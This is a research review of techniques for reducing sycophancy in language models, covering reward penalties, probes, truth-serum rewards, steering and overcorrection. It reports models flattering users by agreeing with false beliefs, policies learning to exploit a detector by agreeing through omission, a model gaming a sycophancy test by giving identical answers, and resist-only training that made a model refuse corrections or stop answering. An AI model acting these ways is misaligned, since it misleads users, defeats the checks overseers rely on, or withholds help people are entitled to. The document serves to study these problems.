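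The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it does not change their relative probabilities. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is closer to the ordinary RLHF solution than any other policy that agrees no more often than the reference model. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. A model that agreed with a false belief half the time before the RL stage would still do so afterwards. This is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is already present after supervised fine-tuning. A larger penalty could reduce agreement further, but it would also move the policy further from the ordinary solution.

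Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that keeps average agreement constant. Agreement can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose a model initially agrees half the time on each of two prompts, and the reward for agreeing is 2 points higher than for disagreeing on the first prompt but the same on the second. With β at 1, a shared penalty of 1 raises agreement to 73% on the first prompt and lowers it to 27% on the second.

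Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty of this general kind. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the internal activity of a 13-billion-parameter reward model. After training on just under 400 examples, the probe was 94% accurate on held-out ones. The first examples contained only matters of opinion and taught the probe to penalise any agreement. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added factual questions on which agreeing with a correct user counted as acceptable.

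They then used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. With the ordinary reward, picking from more comments made how positive the chosen comment was depend more on whether the user had said they liked or disliked the poem. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, picking from more comments reduced this effect.

Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment as empirical support for their shared penalty, but it supports only the general idea, because it involved no reinforcement learning and a user who likes a poem has not made a false claim. Some of the probe's training examples also labelled warm comments on a poem the user liked as sycophantic and neutral ones as acceptable, so the probe may penalise enthusiasm as well as bias. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the chosen comments.

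The main practical difficulty is detecting agreement, because the developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and check every rollout for agreement with it. Checking with a separate language model as large as the policy adds about a tenth to PPO's computation. A probe on the reward model adds almost none, because the reward model already processes every answer.

The policy can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. An answer can endorse a belief by omission, which Shapira and colleagues note is hard to distinguish from neutrality. If the detector misses this, training rewards the policy for agreeing more subtly. Choosing among 32 comments tests this risk only mildly compared with training on hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

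### Other sources of judgement

An AI judge with written principles could avoid labellers' preference for agreement, since the principles can include rewarding corrections, but the evidence is mixed. Papadatos and Freedman repeated their test with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, and sycophancy fell even without the penalty. But Starling-LM, a chat model trained against this reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. The AI that supplied the preferences was also somewhat sycophantic. Written principles can themselves encourage agreement, as with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' criteria for supportiveness, which included rewarding validation.

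When a question has a right answer, a program can reward that answer directly. This should discourage false agreement, but in Yang and colleagues' study, sycophancy scores mostly rose during the stage with verifiable rewards, some only slightly. One likely reason is that ordinary mathematics and coding problems rarely include a user's mistaken opinion, so there is no false agreement to penalise.

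In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy put a user's opinion in every training prompt. Their main method needs neither human judgements nor correct answers. It adapts the Bayesian truth serum, a survey scoring rule that rewards answers more common than respondents predicted.

For each true-or-false question, the policy writes 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". A response's reward is

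log(actual share / predicted share) − D

The actual share is the fraction of the 64 responses that gave the same answer as the response being scored, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of all 64 predictions of that fraction. D is the KL divergence between the group's actual answers and the response's own prediction, so inaccurate predictions lower the reward. If 60% answer "true" and every response predicts 50%, each "true" response gets a reward of 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16 and each "false" response gets −0.22 − 0.02 = −0.24.

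An answer that only repeats the user's opinion gives no information about what the model would otherwise have answered. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a very large group, such an answer receives a lower average reward than an honest one. The proof does not show that training will reduce sycophancy, and the reward cannot correct a misconception that the model itself holds.

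They compared the method with others on SmolLM3 3B, which at first changed 23% of its answers when the user's opinion was added:

| Method | Uses correct answers | Answers changed after training | Gain in accuracy with the opinion present | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | no | 4% | 13 points | 9.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Reward for correct answers | yes | 5% | 17 points | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ |
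| Wei and colleagues' synthetic data | yes | 1% | 22 points | 0.11 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pinpoint tuning | yes | 3% | 19 points | 0.11 × 10¹⁷ |

Synthetic data did best and took about one eighty-fifth of the computation, mainly because the policy did not have to generate 64 responses to each question. The test had only 100 questions and the team trained each version once, so the differences between methods are uncertain. Pinpoint tuning, which retrains only the attention heads most responsible for sycophancy, did not carry over to a differently worded prompt. Accuracy on that prompt fell by 12 points when it included the user's opinion and by 15 points when it did not.

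The truth serum also made little difference to this measure on three of the four other models tested. The share of changed answers rose by 0.7 to 3 points on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Rewarding only accurate predictions worked nearly as well on SmolLM3, which the theory does not explain. On this evidence, synthetic data is the better choice for a developer who has correct answers.

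### Changing or testing the finished model

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers compare its activity on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, take the average difference v, and replace the activity h at some layer with

h − c · v

where c sets the strength. This needs no retraining and adds almost no computation. In 2025, Anthropic identified a direction of this kind for sycophancy, one of several it calls persona vectors. The company showed that it could steer models away from the trait and flag training data likely to encourage it. Yang and colleagues could steer all three of their models in both directions. Results are less consistent elsewhere. Papadatos and Freedman describe an experiment on Llama 2 chat models in which subtracting the direction reduced sycophancy, but adding it unexpectedly did too.

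Telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. *SWAY* (2026) reports that such an instruction left sycophancy largely unchanged in many models and increased it in some. Even the Claude models, which responded best, improved only partly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction reduced how often models switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction also turned correct answers into expressions of uncertainty, at rates of 21.8% for DeepSeek and 20.9% for Doubao, a ByteDance model.

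Testing before release costs far less than retraining, and after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests. But a useless model can score well on a poor test. In one of Mytsyk and colleagues' runs, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. Its sycophancy score improved by 24 points because it changed far fewer answers when a user's opinion was added, but its accuracy fell by 25 points. A useful test must therefore include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

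### Overcorrection

Critics of these remedies worry that a model trained to resist its users will contradict them needlessly. This does happen when the training data contains only reasons to resist. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes training on dialogues in which one model tries to talk another out of its answer. One version learned only to resist wrong suggestions, while another also learned to accept right ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

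| Training | Resisted a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Resisting and accepting | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist almost stopped accepting corrections, and in some runs it refused to answer questions at all. Its accuracy hardly changed when the user challenged it, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only this change. Balanced training avoided the problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the same precaution, pairing prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right.

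Balance does not always work. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated two situations that lead a model to change its answer, one in which the user objects without giving evidence and one in which the user supplies a relevant passage. They used DPO to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset made it abandon right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 54 points less often when shown evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence removed that side effect and still reduced giving in by 26 points. On a mathematics dataset, however, the same joint training made the model give in 11 points more often. Across four models, joint training failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 cases.

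Before training, Qwen3 8B gave in the least often of the models, at 17%, but training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four datasets. Training that helps a very sycophantic model can therefore harm one that is already fairly robust.

Ma and colleagues found a possible cause inside the models. Many of the same components were active in both behaviors, and the steering directions for the two partly overlapped, so suppressing one behavior tends to suppress the other. Removing the overlap before steering gave modest gains that varied by model. The dialogues in the 2024 experiment did not separate evidence from pressure, which may be why balanced training looked more successful there.

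### What users prefer and what developers report

A model can avoid sounding cold more easily than it can avoid contradicting users, because developers can train it to disagree kindly. Jain and colleagues also warn that politeness and cooperation can look like sycophancy even when they are useful, so a single sycophancy score may lead developers to suppress the wrong behavior.

The evidence on what users prefer is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic answers, but in a randomised study from 2024, María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy reduced trust, even when participants could check the model's answers for themselves. People may dislike flattery when they can see that it is wrong, and they can check a fact more easily than a judgement about their own quarrel. Companies face risks whether they reduce sycophancy or leave it in place. Yang and colleagues note that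 OpenAI has faced both lawsuits over harm linked to sycophancy and a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

The companies have published more about their aims than about their training. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says ChatGPT should avoid empty validation. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. The figures compare two complete models, so they do not show which change in training was responsible. Google DeepMind said only that Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy" compared with earlier versions.

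Both companies have since released newer models. Claude Fable 5's near-zero score in the *Pander Score* comparison gives some outside support for Anthropic's claim of progress, but only for single exchanges in ordinary conversation.
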